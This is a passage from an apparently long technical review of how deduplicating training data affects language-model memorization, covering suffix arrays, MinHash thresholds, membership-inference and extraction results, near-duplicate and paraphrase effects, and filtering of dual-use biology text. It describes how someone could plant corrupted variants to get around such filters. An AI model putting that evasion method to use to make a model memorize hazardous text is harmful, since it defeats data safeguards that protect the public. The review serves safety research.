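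Private training seems to prevent memorization in practice. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) found that it removed all measurable memorization from a small language model. VaultGemma's developers ran the standard extraction test on about a million training samples and detected no memorization, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

The privacy protection makes VaultGemma a much weaker model. It performs about as well as GPT-2, which is several years older. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. The two models differ in more than privacy, but Feldman's theory would predict a large loss of factual knowledge.

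## Retraining on deduplicated text

To measure the effect of removing copies rather than planting them, researchers have to train one model on ordinary data and another on the same data without its repeats. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment on which most later claims about deduplication and memorization rest. To find the repeats in hundreds of gigabytes of text, the researchers used two methods that miss different kinds of repeats.

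### Finding repeated strings

One method looks for strings of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document. It builds a suffix array, a sorted list of all the text's suffixes (a suffix is everything from a given position to the end), because comparing every pair of positions in the data would take far too long.

Take two short documents, "hold at 1,263 for 25 minutes" and "fire and hold at 1,263 then cool", and suppose that three matching words are enough. The program joins the documents into one sequence of 13 words, which has 13 suffixes, and sorts these as a dictionary would. Part of the sorted list looks like this:

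| Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 2 | at 1,263 for 25 minutes fire … |
| 10 | at 1,263 then cool |
| 13 | cool |
| 7 | fire and hold at 1,263 … |
| 4 | for 25 minutes fire … |
| 1 | hold at 1,263 for 25 … |
| 9 | hold at 1,263 then cool |

Suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other in the array, so the program only has to compare each entry with the one below it. The last two entries share their first three words, "hold at 1,263", so the program deletes that phrase from one of the documents. Building the array for C4, a 350 GB collection of web pages, took less than 12 hours on a single large machine.

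Lee and colleagues inspected matches of 25 tokens, found no coincidental ones, and doubled the length to set a cautious 50-token minimum. This protects harmless text but lets short copies through. Marlow Brown's list of ingredients and weights probably takes fewer than 50 tokens, so the method would miss a site that copied only the list. It would also miss a copy of the whole page in which somebody had changed one word in every 20.

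The method also cuts strings out of documents rather than removing whole documents. Lee and colleagues warn that it could delete the line that credits a source but keep the text the line refers to. Similarly, if potters print the same long safety warning under many different recipes, the method would remove most of the warnings but leave the recipes.

### Finding similar documents

The other method, MinHash, compares whole documents. It breaks each one into overlapping sequences of five words and estimates how many of these the two documents have in common. The measure is the Jaccard index:

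J(A, B) = (sequences found in both A and B) / (sequences found in A or B or both)

With sequences of two words instead of five, "fire to 1,263 then cool slowly" and "fire to 1,263 then cool quickly" have five sequences each. They share four and have six distinct sequences between them, so J = 4/6, or about 0.67.

C4 contains about 360 million documents, far too many to compare pair by pair. MinHash avoids this with hash functions, which assign each sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. For each document, the program keeps the lowest number. In the example, each of the six sequences is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the two documents match only if that sequence is one of the four they share. The chance of a match is therefore 4/6, the Jaccard index. Repeating this with many hash functions gives an estimate of how similar the documents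 are.

Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20. They examined a pair of documents more closely if all 20 lowest numbers matched in at least one group, which happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This is about 99.5% for documents with a Jaccard index of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 2% at 0.6. They then calculated the actual index for each pair they had picked out. A pair counted as duplicates if this index was above 0.8 and the documents also had an edit similarity above 0.8, where

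edit similarity = 1 − (token changes needed to turn one document into the other) / (length of the longer one)

A Jaccard threshold of 0.8 is still in use. Borkar and colleagues used it to exclude duplicates from their classifier's data, and *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a large collection of mathematical web text, uses it too. But two datasets with the same nominal threshold may not be equally clean. *Nemotron-CC-Math* uses only 20 groups of 13 hash functions. By the same kind of formula, these settings detect about 68% of the pairs whose Jaccard index is exactly 0.8, compared with 99.5% for the settings of Lee and colleagues.

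Scattered edits lower the Jaccard index quickly, because each changed word alters five sequences. A 200-word page has 196 five-word sequences. If five widely spaced words are changed, the two versions share 171 of 221 distinct sequences, and the index falls to 0.77. MinHash with a threshold of 0.8 would keep both pages, although 97.5% of the words are the same.

MinHash also misses quotations. If a 1,000-word article includes a 100-word recipe, the article and the original recipe page have a Jaccard index of only about 0.1. A suffix array would find the copied recipe, since that method catches repeated strings of at least 50 tokens. MinHash can, however, catch copied documents that are shorter than this. The two methods overlap a good deal in practice, since 77% of the documents that MinHash removed from C4 also contained a repeated 50-token string.

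MinHash can delete details that occur only once. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in C4 were computer-generated pages, such as flight advertisements that were identical except for the cities and dates. If a pottery site published hundreds of recipes using one long template, the method might keep a single page and discard the rest, including numbers that appeared nowhere else. Any removal of dangerous numbers this way would be accidental, and useful numbers could be lost too.

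### Three versions of C4

C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but Lee and colleagues still found that about 3% of the documents were near-duplicates of others and 7% of the tokens belonged to repeated strings. One 61-word sentence of filler about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each of three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated strings. Each model made about two passes over its data. They then had each model generate 100,000 samples without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a copied run of at least 50:

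| Training data | Copied after one pass | Copied after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Without repeated strings | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Lee and colleagues summarize this as a tenfold reduction. After two passes, the reduction is closer to sixfold for removing duplicate documents and ninefold for removing duplicate strings. Copying increased during the second pass in both models trained on deduplicated data, as expected when a model sees each remaining copy again. But it decreased in the model trained on the original data, and there was only one model of this size per dataset, so these changes may be due to chance. The gap between the original and deduplicated versions is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

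The researchers also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of C4 documents. When a document had duplicates in the training data, the model trained on the original C4 closely matched the real continuation more than 40% of the time. The other two models still copied these documents more often than documents that never had duplicates. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that stricter deduplication may be necessary.

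Removing the repeats did not make the models worse at predicting text. Models trained on the three versions had similar perplexity on ordinary C4 pages. On Wikipedia text, the model trained without repeated strings had a perplexity almost 3 points lower than the model trained on the original, while repeated runs of a smaller model differed by only about 1 point. Training on the version without near-duplicate documents also took slightly fewer steps (146,000 instead of 152,000).

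This experiment's main weakness as a guide to controlling hazardous specifics is that it counts all copied text alike. Lee and colleagues observed that much of the text the models reproduced was fairly innocuous. A tenfold drop in an average dominated by advertisements and page templates may be weak evidence about memorization of a technical procedure with a few dozen copies. They also measured general competence only by perplexity and did not test tasks that depend on remembering facts.

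### Later tests of the same models

Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples each from the model trained on the original C4 and the one trained without repeated strings. They then counted the distinct 400-character strings in the samples that also appeared in the training data. They chose that length to count only copies long enough for the 50-token method to have removed. The first model produced 1,427,212 such strings, about 21 times as many as the second model's 68,090.

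Deduplication did less to stop an attacker from recognizing real training text among a model's outputs. Kandpal and colleagues tested three membership-inference scores. The AUC fell from 76% to 67% for the score based on zlib compression, and from 86% to 68% for the score based on a comparison with the same text in lower case. The best score, which compares the model with a second language model, fell only from 88% to 87%. They suspect that the few passages a model still recites after deduplication are unusual in a way that makes them easy to identify. Somebody searching for a recipe would therefore find far less training text, but could still pick it out fairly well.

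*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports a test of whether all three models, when prompted, could continue passages exactly, with the passages grouped by their number of copies in the original C4. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained on the original recited 3.6% and the model trained without repeated strings recited 1.2%. Deduplication helped for passages with up to about 100 copies, but not for those with more. Passages with at least 408 copies were still significantly easier to extract than any others.

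The researchers' explanation is that no practical method finds every duplicate. A page with hundreds of exact copies usually has altered copies too, and a model can learn the common wording from those. With 40 copies, Marlow Brown would fall in the range where deduplication helped. If the recipe became as popular as a standard software licence, removing its exact copies might help very little.

Deduplication cut unprompted copying by a factor of ten or twenty, but it made no difference to the most duplicated passages in this test. This may seem odd, since the regeneration curve suggests that heavily duplicated text makes up much of what a model recites without a prompt. The likely reason is that, after deduplication, a model may almost never begin a certain advertisement unprompted, yet still continue it when a user supplies the opening. Deduplication therefore protects better against accidental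 recitation than against a user who already has part of the text.

These three studies agree, but they are not independent experiments, because they all tested the same models, each trained once, on versions of a single web corpus.

### Where deduplication made little difference

The Pythia models allow a comparison at larger sizes, up to 12 billion parameters. Their developers trained one series on the Pile and another on a deduplicated copy of it. Biderman and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of its training sequences and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the original Pile did so for 1.62% of sequences. The models trained on deduplicated data did so only slightly less often.

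Biderman and colleagues suggest that the number of passes may be responsible. The deduplicated Pile was smaller, and the models trained on it made 1.5 passes, while the ordinary models made about one. A passage with 40 copies therefore dropped from 40 exposures to an average of 1.5, while a passage that was already unique rose from 1 to 1.5. If most passages in the Pile are unique, small increases for many passages could partly offset the large decreases for a few.

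The results also depend on how memorization is measured. Biderman and colleagues looked at the whole training set, where heavily copied passages are a minority, whereas *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* selected passages by their original number of copies. Biderman and colleagues also tested each series of models on its own training data. Deduplication removes many heavily copied passages from the test as well as from training, so the share of passages recited could have fallen a little even if no single passage had become harder to extract.

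Some repetition also survived deduplication. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* finds, in the deduplicated Pile, memorized passages whose last 32 tokens occur more than five times. Strings of this length are too short for a 50-token filter to remove, but long enough to count in the Pythia test.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found no significant effect at all. They compared C4 with the same version without near-duplicate documents that Lee and colleagues had used, but they measured memorization differently, by extending Feldman's definition from labels to documents. For a document x, their score is

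mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given all the real text before each one. To calculate the scores, the researchers trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. The distribution of scores was nearly the same before and after deduplication, and the most strongly memorized documents were largely unaffected.

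This follows largely from the definition. Suppose the data contains 40 copies of the Marlow Brown page. A model that doesn't train on one particular copy will almost certainly train on some of the other 39, since the chance that a random quarter of the data contains none of them is about 1 in 75,000. Leaving out one copy therefore makes hardly any difference, and the page gets a low score however well the models have memorized it. Documents with high scores have few or no duplicates, and deduplication leaves them in place. Deduplication can even raise a page's score by deleting the other 39 copies, because the remaining copy is then the only place where a model can learn the recipe.

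The filter was also mild, removing only about 3% of the documents. Zhang and colleagues could still easily find near-duplicates in what remained, such as placeholder alumni pages for various schools that were identical except for the names. Their result is therefore compatible with the large drop in recitation that Lee and colleagues measured on the same data.

One of their examples bears directly on hazardous specifics. Among the highly memorized texts in a collection of news pages was a recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles, complete with quantities. Models trained on it predicted its tokens 58 percentage points more accurately than models that were not. The recipe evidently had few if any other copies, so deduplication would not have prevented this. However, the models went through their data 60 times, far more than a large model would typically see a page like this in training, and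 they began to overfit after about five passes. Predicting each token from the correct preceding text is also easier than reciting a whole recipe.

### Removing every copy

Deduplication leaves one copy of a passage in the training data, which could explain why a model still recites it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when no copy remains. They trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document. The 1.6-billion-parameter model exactly reproduced the next 25 tokens of 151,598 documents. They then deleted every occurrence of these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

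The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one. A much stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch sharing even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, reduced the share to about 1%. Most of the passages the models could still complete were predictable from a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

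In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the passages, although none appeared verbatim in its training data.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) had more success with email addresses. The researchers fine-tuned a model in stages and found 177 addresses that it started reciting after training on text that overlapped with them, although the data contained no exact duplicates. They then removed all text matching the names in the addresses from that stage and repeated the training. The model no longer recited 167 of the 177.

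Removal can evidently work if it also covers partial matches. A simple rule can find partial matches of an email address, because the address usually contains a person's name. Filtering out five-token overlaps is much less practical for ordinary prose. Lee and colleagues found that matches shorter than 10 tokens are very common, so such a filter would also delete a lot of unrelated text. Searching for every variant of a dangerous procedure would require the developer to know the procedure first, and the main attraction of copy control is that it doesn't require this knowledge.

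### Models larger than these

No retraining comparison published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test deduplication on a model larger than the 2023 Pythia models. Companies may have run such comparisons without publishing them. The recent experiments that completely removed passages used models of at most 2.8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained the larger Hubble models on a corpus that was already deduplicated, so those models don't provide the comparison either. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, still relies on Lee's and Kandpal's work for the claim that deduplication reduces memorization. It describes Kandpal's work as a confirmation by retraining, although Kandpal and colleagues tested models that Lee and colleagues had already trained.

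The closest thing to evidence from a larger model comes from OPT, a family of models trained on deduplicated data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports that the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with only 125 million parameters. But OPT's training data left out parts of the Pile and added many other sources, so the researchers could not tell whether deduplication or the different data was responsible.

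The results from small models probably won't carry over exactly to larger ones. A larger model needs fewer exposures to store a passage, so a single remaining copy is riskier. Larger models may also treat more kinds of text as repeats. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning but different wording change their parameters in the same way. For such a model, the blogger's paraphrase of Marlow Brown might act partly like another copy of the recipe, which neither a suffix array nor MinHash would detect. The paper studies wasted training rather than recitation, so it does not show that paraphrases help a model recite the original page.

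Cost probably explains much of the gap, because a direct comparison requires training a large model twice, once on data the developer expects to be worse. A cheaper design would deduplicate a random half of the repeated passages and compare how well a single model recites each half. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments within a single training run, changing 1.8% of the data, and found that the experiments barely affected one another or the model's general performance. Their largest model had only 2.7 billion parameters, but a developer could add a similar test to a much larger run it already planned.

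## Near-duplicates and paraphrases that remain after deduplication

Pages tend to change as people copy them, and exact matching misses many of the altered copies. The value of limiting duplicates therefore depends on how much each altered copy helps a model memorize the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured this by planting altered copies and comparing their effect with that of exact copies.

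### How much an altered copy counts

The researchers had a language model write 200 canaries of 100 tokens each and chose at random which ones to plant. They inserted each chosen canary into a book as one exact copy and nine altered copies. They then trained an existing model further for one pass over 100 such books, 8.8 million tokens in total, and measured how well membership inference separated the planted canaries from the rest.

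To convert the result into copies, they repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies and no altered ones. Suppose the ten mixed versions of a canary give the same AUC as ν exact copies. One of the ten is itself exact, so the nine altered copies together did the work of ν − 1 exact ones. The exact duplicate equivalent, written ρ, is the average contribution of one altered copy:

ρ = (ν − 1) / (n − 1)

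where n is the total number of versions, here 10. A ρ of 1 means that an altered copy adds as much as an exact one, and a ρ of 0 means that it adds nothing. In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, each altered copy had 10 of its 100 tokens replaced, and the AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies. This gives ρ = 5.36 / 9, or about 0.60.

Across four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, ρ averaged 0.60 to 0.65 when 10% of the tokens were replaced, so two copies altered this much contributed more to memorization than one exact copy. When half the tokens were replaced, ρ was still 0.13 to 0.19.

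Inserting text weakened a copy less. When the researchers cut a canary into 20-token pieces, ρ was 0.83 with one random token between the pieces and 0.70 with ten. Scattering the same pieces separately through the training data gave only 0.48, so the models were evidently connecting the pieces across the gaps. Changing the order had a larger effect, and reversing the relative order of just 10% of token pairs lowered ρ to about 0.53. Even with 10-token pieces shuffled until half the pairs were out of order, ρ was still 0.44, compared with 0.31 for pieces of that length scattered separately. By this measure, a forum member who adds comments between the steps of a recipe weakens the copy less than one who rearranges it.

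These values barely changed with the learning rate or the membership test, and they were similar for GPT-Neo models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The absolute amount of memorization varied much more. After ten exact copies, the AUC was 61% for a 125-million-parameter model and nearly perfect for the largest one. So ρ measures how much an altered copy adds to memorization relative to an exact one, but not how many copies a model needs to memorize a text.

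Shilov and colleagues also tested recitation. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter model the first 50 tokens of each canary and scored how closely its output matched the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.31 after ten exact copies and 0.06 after one. One exact copy plus nine with 10% of their tokens replaced gave 0.17, and replacing half the tokens instead gave 0.07. Lightly edited copies therefore make recitation noticeably more likely. Membership inference can detect the effect of heavily edited copies, but they add almost nothing to what the model recites.

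### One recipe and thirty variants

The measure allows a rough count of effective copies:

effective copies = exact copies + ρ × altered copies

Suppose that deduplication leaves one exact copy of the Marlow Brown page and 30 variants, each with about a tenth of its tokens changed. With ρ at 0.6, these act like 1 + 30 × 0.6 = 19 copies. Before deduplication, 40 exact copies and the same 30 variants would have acted like 58. Deduplication therefore cuts the number of exact copies by a factor of 40 but the effective number by a factor of only about three. Keeping five exact copies instead of one would raise the effective number from 19 to 23, which makes little difference with this many variants.

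This calculation assumes that each variant adds the same amount no matter how many there are, although the experiment used only nine. It also assumes that a value measured by membership inference applies to recitation, and that results from further training of small models carry over to training a large model from scratch. In the experiment, all ten versions of a canary were in the same book. In a full training run they would be much further apart, which would give the model more time to forget each one.

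Which tokens change also matters for hazardous specifics. The researchers replaced tokens at random. If each of Marlow Brown's eight numbers is one token, a variant with 10% of its tokens replaced keeps all eight with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so only about 13 of the 30 variants would contain the complete recipe. But each correct number would appear in about 27 of the 30, so a model that learned the most common value in each position could still assemble the whole recipe.

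People choose which parts of a page to change. If a potter rewords the instructions but copies the numbers, a model may learn the numbers almost as well from that variant as from an exact copy. A site that reuses the page's wording for a different glaze changes only the numbers. That variant might have a high ρ, because most of its tokens match, but the model learns nothing from it about the weights in Marlow Brown and may even learn competing ones. A developer could estimate the risk better by counting the pages that give the same values than by counting near-duplicates of any kind.

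### Altered copies in a deduplicated dataset

SlimPajama, an open training dataset of 627 billion tokens, shows how common altered copies are. Its developers eliminated almost half the original data by removing documents that closely resembled others. Shilov and colleagues then picked 100 passages of 100 tokens that each still had about 1,000 exact copies. They searched 5% of the dataset for variants and scaled up the results. They measured the distance between two passages as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other.

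On average, each passage had 1,000 exact copies and about 4,000 variants within 14 changes. In the planting experiments, copies this close had a ρ of 0.6 to 1.0, so the variants would add at least 2,400 effective copies. There were more than 20,000 variants within 50 changes, and those near 50 had a ρ of about 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers also planted real variants from SlimPajama, which behaved much like the artificial ones, with a ρ of 0.71 for up to 10 changes and 0.32 for 41 to 50.

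Passages with about 100 exact copies are closer to the case of Marlow Brown. For these, the total including versions with up to 8 changes was twice the number of exact copies, and with up to 20 changes it was ten times that number. More than 50 million passages in SlimPajama occur at least 100 times. But the researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated text and don't expect a random passage to have many variants, so an obscure procedure might have only a few.

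Many of the variants also come from templates. Wikipedia articles about French communes, for example, are almost identical except for the name and a few facts. The specifics differ between pages in such a group, so thousands of near-duplicates may do little to help a model memorize any one page's details. Other examples, such as nearly verbatim excerpts from books, do repeat the same content.

A further round of deduplication would miss many of these variants. The researchers estimated that if a developer removed every variant sharing a 50-token string with the original passage, about 2,500 variants per passage would remain within 20 changes of it, and 6,000 within 30. Even if the developer matched on 20-token strings, thousands would remain between 20 and 50 changes away.

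### Two results on paraphrases

A paraphrase can repeat all of a page's content while sharing few of its word sequences. Shilov and colleagues had three language models paraphrase each canary nine times and planted the paraphrases alongside one exact copy. The paraphrases had a ρ of 0.13 for Llama 3 8B, 0.21 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for GPT-4o. ρ was higher for models whose paraphrases shared more four-token sequences with the original. At these values, ten paraphrases of Marlow Brown would add only about one to three effective copies.

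Shared meaning seemed to matter little. When the researchers replaced 10 tokens in each altered copy, ρ was 0.65 with plausible substitutes and 0.54 with random ones. Replacing 15 tokens with plausible substitutes lowered ρ to 0.52, about the same as 10 random replacements. Meaning may still have had a small effect, because GPT-4o's paraphrases had a slightly higher ρ than copies with 25 random replacements (0.34 compared with 0.29), even though they shared slightly fewer four-token sequences with the original (29 compared with 33).

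The Hubble project, which planted invented biographies in training data, got a seemingly opposite result. Wei and colleagues trained two extra models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the training data for these models, they replaced the repeated copies of each biography with the same number of different paraphrases. A program checked that every paraphrase kept all the personal details.

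They then repeated their simulated attacks on the biographies. When the attacker knew every fact but one and chose from a list of candidates, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies gave the right answer 100% of the time, compared with 89% for the model trained on paraphrases. But when the attacker had only a name, the model trained on paraphrases was more accurate at high copy counts.

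The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Shilov and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to one particular wording, and a paraphrase does little to raise that because it uses different words. Wei and colleagues measured whether a model can connect a name with a date or an email address. Every paraphrase contains the same name and the same date or address, so those few tokens are still repeated exactly.

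Paraphrases may also make the connection between a name and a fact easier to learn. In exact copies, the same sentence always comes just before a given fact, so a model can learn to predict the fact from that sentence without linking it directly to the name. In the original Hubble models, attacks that used little more than a name did tend to work less well for facts later in the biography, although email addresses and random identifiers were exceptions. Paraphrases change the words around the fact, which makes the name a more reliable clue. Wei and colleagues similarly propose that paraphrases build a stronger memory for meaning, but they did not test this separately.

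Model size may also be part of the answer. Shilov and colleagues used small models and caution that larger ones trained from scratch might rely more on meaning. In Hubble, the advantage of paraphrases depended on the size of the model and the form of the question, and the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not generate the facts itself. The benefit did not extend to test questions. Both models also trained on paraphrased versions of these, and neither did better than guessing on the originals.

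A model trained on many retellings of a hazardous procedure might be unable to recite any one page but still give the right temperature when asked about the procedure by name. That ability is more useful to someone who wants to misuse the model, and removing exact copies does nothing to prevent it. A developer who tests only with the opening words of the original page would underestimate the risk. However, Wei and colleagues saw the advantage of paraphrases over exact copies only at high copy counts, and they tested single facts. A procedure that two or three people have retold is much less worrying. Their result also doesn't imply that removing exact copies makes a model better at answering from a name alone, because they compared equal numbers of copies and paraphrases.

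### Completing text after its removal

A model can learn a passage from near-duplicates even when the original is missing from its training data. Liu and colleagues deleted every occurrence of the passages a model had memorized, then trained a new model from scratch, and it could still complete about 40% of them. One of the passages it completed was from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The training data still contained a version that replaced some of the words with an ellipsis and another that wrote "state" without a capital letter. Bordt and Pawelczyk, who repeated the experiment, note that many of the texts their starting model had memorized were software licences and similar boilerplate. Such text comes in many slightly different versions, so removing one exact wording probably leaves many near-duplicates.

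Liu and colleagues also tried stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter string with one of the 151,598 target passages. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

| Shared string that triggers deletion | Target passages still completed | Training text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact match) | 40.1% | 99.95% |
| 20 tokens | 8.0% | 99.4% |
| 10 tokens | 2.6% | 98.4% |
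| 5 tokens | 1.1% | 69% |

The 10-token filter seems to offer the best tradeoff. It prevented most of the completions that survived exact removal while deleting less than 2% of the training text. The 5-token filter prevented slightly more but deleted almost a third of the text. The completions that survived exact removal included informative text, such as a definition of dyslexia, while those that survived the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns such as the alphabet. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model completed a passage by doing anything more creative than reconstructing it from similar text or continuing a pattern.

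This is encouraging for arbitrary details, since a model can't work out a figure like 245 g of silica from a general pattern. If a developer already has the Marlow Brown page, a 10-token filter should also remove most of its altered copies. Filtering against a few thousand dangerous pages would probably remove far less than 2% of harmless text, because the experiment filtered against more than 150,000 passages. But the developer needs the list of pages first, and the filter would miss any paraphrase that shares no 10-token string with a listed page.

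Someone who wanted a model to memorize a text could get around filters like these. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts of about 250 tokens that the models had almost certainly never been trained on. They generated up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each text and fine-tuned existing models on them. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word from versions in which random tokens replaced about half of the text. Training on separate 25-token chunks mostly failed. Larger models were generally better at recovering the text.

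Liu and colleagues point out that this is also a weakness of Goldfish loss, the training method that skips some tokens of each text. If the method skips different tokens in each near-duplicate, the model can learn the tokens skipped in one version from another version. The experiment is an extreme case, though, because fine-tuning on thousands of versions of one text gives that text far more weight than it would have in ordinary training data.

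### Stricter thresholds for a whole dataset

Deduplicating a whole dataset is harder than removing known passages, because every document must be compared with every other. The developer must also choose how similar two texts have to be for one to be removed. Replacing one token in a 100-token passage always leaves an unbroken string of at least 50 tokens, so a filter that matches 50-token strings still catches the copy. Two well-placed replacements can leave three strings of about 33 tokens each, which the filter misses.

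The table below shows how likely a match is if the replacements fall at random. The last column gives the approximate Jaccard index of two long documents that differ to the same degree. If a fraction r of the tokens has changed, about q = (1 − r)⁵ of the five-token sequences remain unchanged, and the index is q / (2 − q). Shilov and colleagues measured the values of ρ for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Tokens replaced out of 100 | ρ | Still shares a 50-token string | Still shares a 20-token string | Jaccard index |
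|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 17% | 99.9% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.7% | 81% | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.45 | almost never | 14% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.19 | almost never | almost never | 0.02 |

The usual Jaccard threshold of 0.8 would miss the copies in every row, even those that count for more than three quarters of an exact copy. Real edits often fall close together and leave longer strings intact, so the filters do better on web text than these figures suggest. In SlimPajama, a 50-token filter would have removed many of the variants with 10 or fewer changes.

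Lowering the threshold catches more variants but also deletes more harmless text. A Jaccard threshold of 0.4 would catch most copies of a page with a tenth of the words changed, but it would also merge many more pages that share only a template, such as the articles on French communes. A 20-token rule cuts common phrases and standard notices out of otherwise unrelated documents. Shilov and colleagues warn that strictly removing repeated strings can make documents incoherent and lose a substantial amount of valuable data.

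### FOLD and PUFFER

Training collections also keep growing. A recipe page that stays online can appear in every new web crawl, so forty crawls could add forty copies unless the developer compares each new batch with everything kept so far. Two systems from 2026 make this comparison at large scale, and both look for shared word sequences, as MinHash does.

*FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) links each document to its most similar neighbours in a graph. It checks a new document by following these links towards similar ones instead of searching the whole collection. In a test on 3 million web documents, comparing every pair took five days. A standard MinHash pipeline took two hours and found 92% of the pairs with a Jaccard index of at least 0.7. On collections of 30 million documents, FOLD found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that such a pipeline finds, at up to eight times the speed.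 If the 92% also holds for the larger collections, FOLD finds at least 86% to 89% of all near-duplicates above the threshold.

*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system that the AI company Zyphra built for larger collections. The system reduces each document to 16 short numerical keys, which take up 128 bytes in total, and stores them on disk instead of in memory. It indexed a billion documents in about 1.75 hours, not counting the time to calculate the keys. Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion documents, for which the keys would fill about 4 terabytes. FOLD's code was not available, so Yang and colleagues tested a similar kind of graph index, which needed more than 900 GiB of memory before it reached half a billion documents.

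PUFFER removes a new document as soon as one of its keys matches a stored one, without calculating how similar the two documents are. Each key summarizes a group of hash values, so the chance of a match follows the same kind of formula as for MinHash. If each of the 16 keys summarizes eight hash values, for example, the system catches about 95% of pairs with an index of 0.8, but it also matches 24% of pairs at 0.6 and 6% at 0.5. Pages built on one long template therefore have many chances to match by accident.

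FOLD and PUFFER apply a similarity threshold to a huge collection more efficiently, but neither solves the problem of the 30 variants, because most variants with a tenth of their words changed fall well below the usual thresholds. Both systems compare whole documents, so they would also tend to miss a recipe quoted in a long article. PUFFER's index records only whether a key has occurred, so it can enforce a limit of one copy but would need counts to enforce a limit of five.

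### Matching by meaning

Semantic deduplication is the only one of these methods that aims at paraphrases. A trained model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and documents whose embeddings are very close are removed. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made training smaller language models up to 15% more efficient. They suspect that stricter matching of wording would save even more, because the models in their tests memorized wording much more than meaning. That argument is about efficiency, but for hazardous specifics, the Hubble result is a reason to care about paraphrases even if they add little to verbatim memorization.

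One obstacle to comparing embeddings is the amount of computation required. In a talk on the removal experiment, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) called it too much for trillions of tokens. The developer has to run every document through a neural network, which takes far more computation than hashing its word sequences.

Accuracy is probably a bigger obstacle for recipes. An embedding mostly reflects what a document is about, so recipes for two brown glazes with the same ingredients but different weights would have very similar embeddings. A loose threshold would delete one of them, although a potter might need both. A strict threshold would keep both but might also keep the blogger's paraphrase of Marlow Brown, especially if the eight numbers take up only a few lines of a post mostly about the day of the firing.

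## Experiments on hazardous subject matter

No study published since mid-2025 appears to have varied the number of copies of a dangerous procedure, or of a harmless technical stand-in, and then tested whether a model could give the details. The experiments that planted text in training data used biographies, book passages and test questions, so the evidence linking copy counts to hazardous specifics is indirect.

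The closest experiment on dose, *No Safe Dose* (2026), varied the share of unsafe images in the training data of image generators, rather than the number of copies of each image. Even when a classifier had removed every image it judged unsafe, the models still produced unsafe images, and the unsafe rate was 23.1% when the remaining data consisted of real web images. But an image generator can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, which is probably easier than guessing a specific value such as a kiln temperature.

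Experiments on language models have mostly removed training text by subject. The filtered models show how much a model loses without text on a subject. The unfiltered comparison models can be just as informative, because some were trained on deduplicated data.

### Filtering out dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. They measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that experts wrote about harmless biology closely related to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25%.

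The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from deduplicated web text, and the last 50 billion included extra instructional and subject-specific material. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the web documents. A stricter version of the filter deleted every flagged document. A milder version did this for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it deleted only the flagged documents that a classifier selected. Running the term filter and then the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

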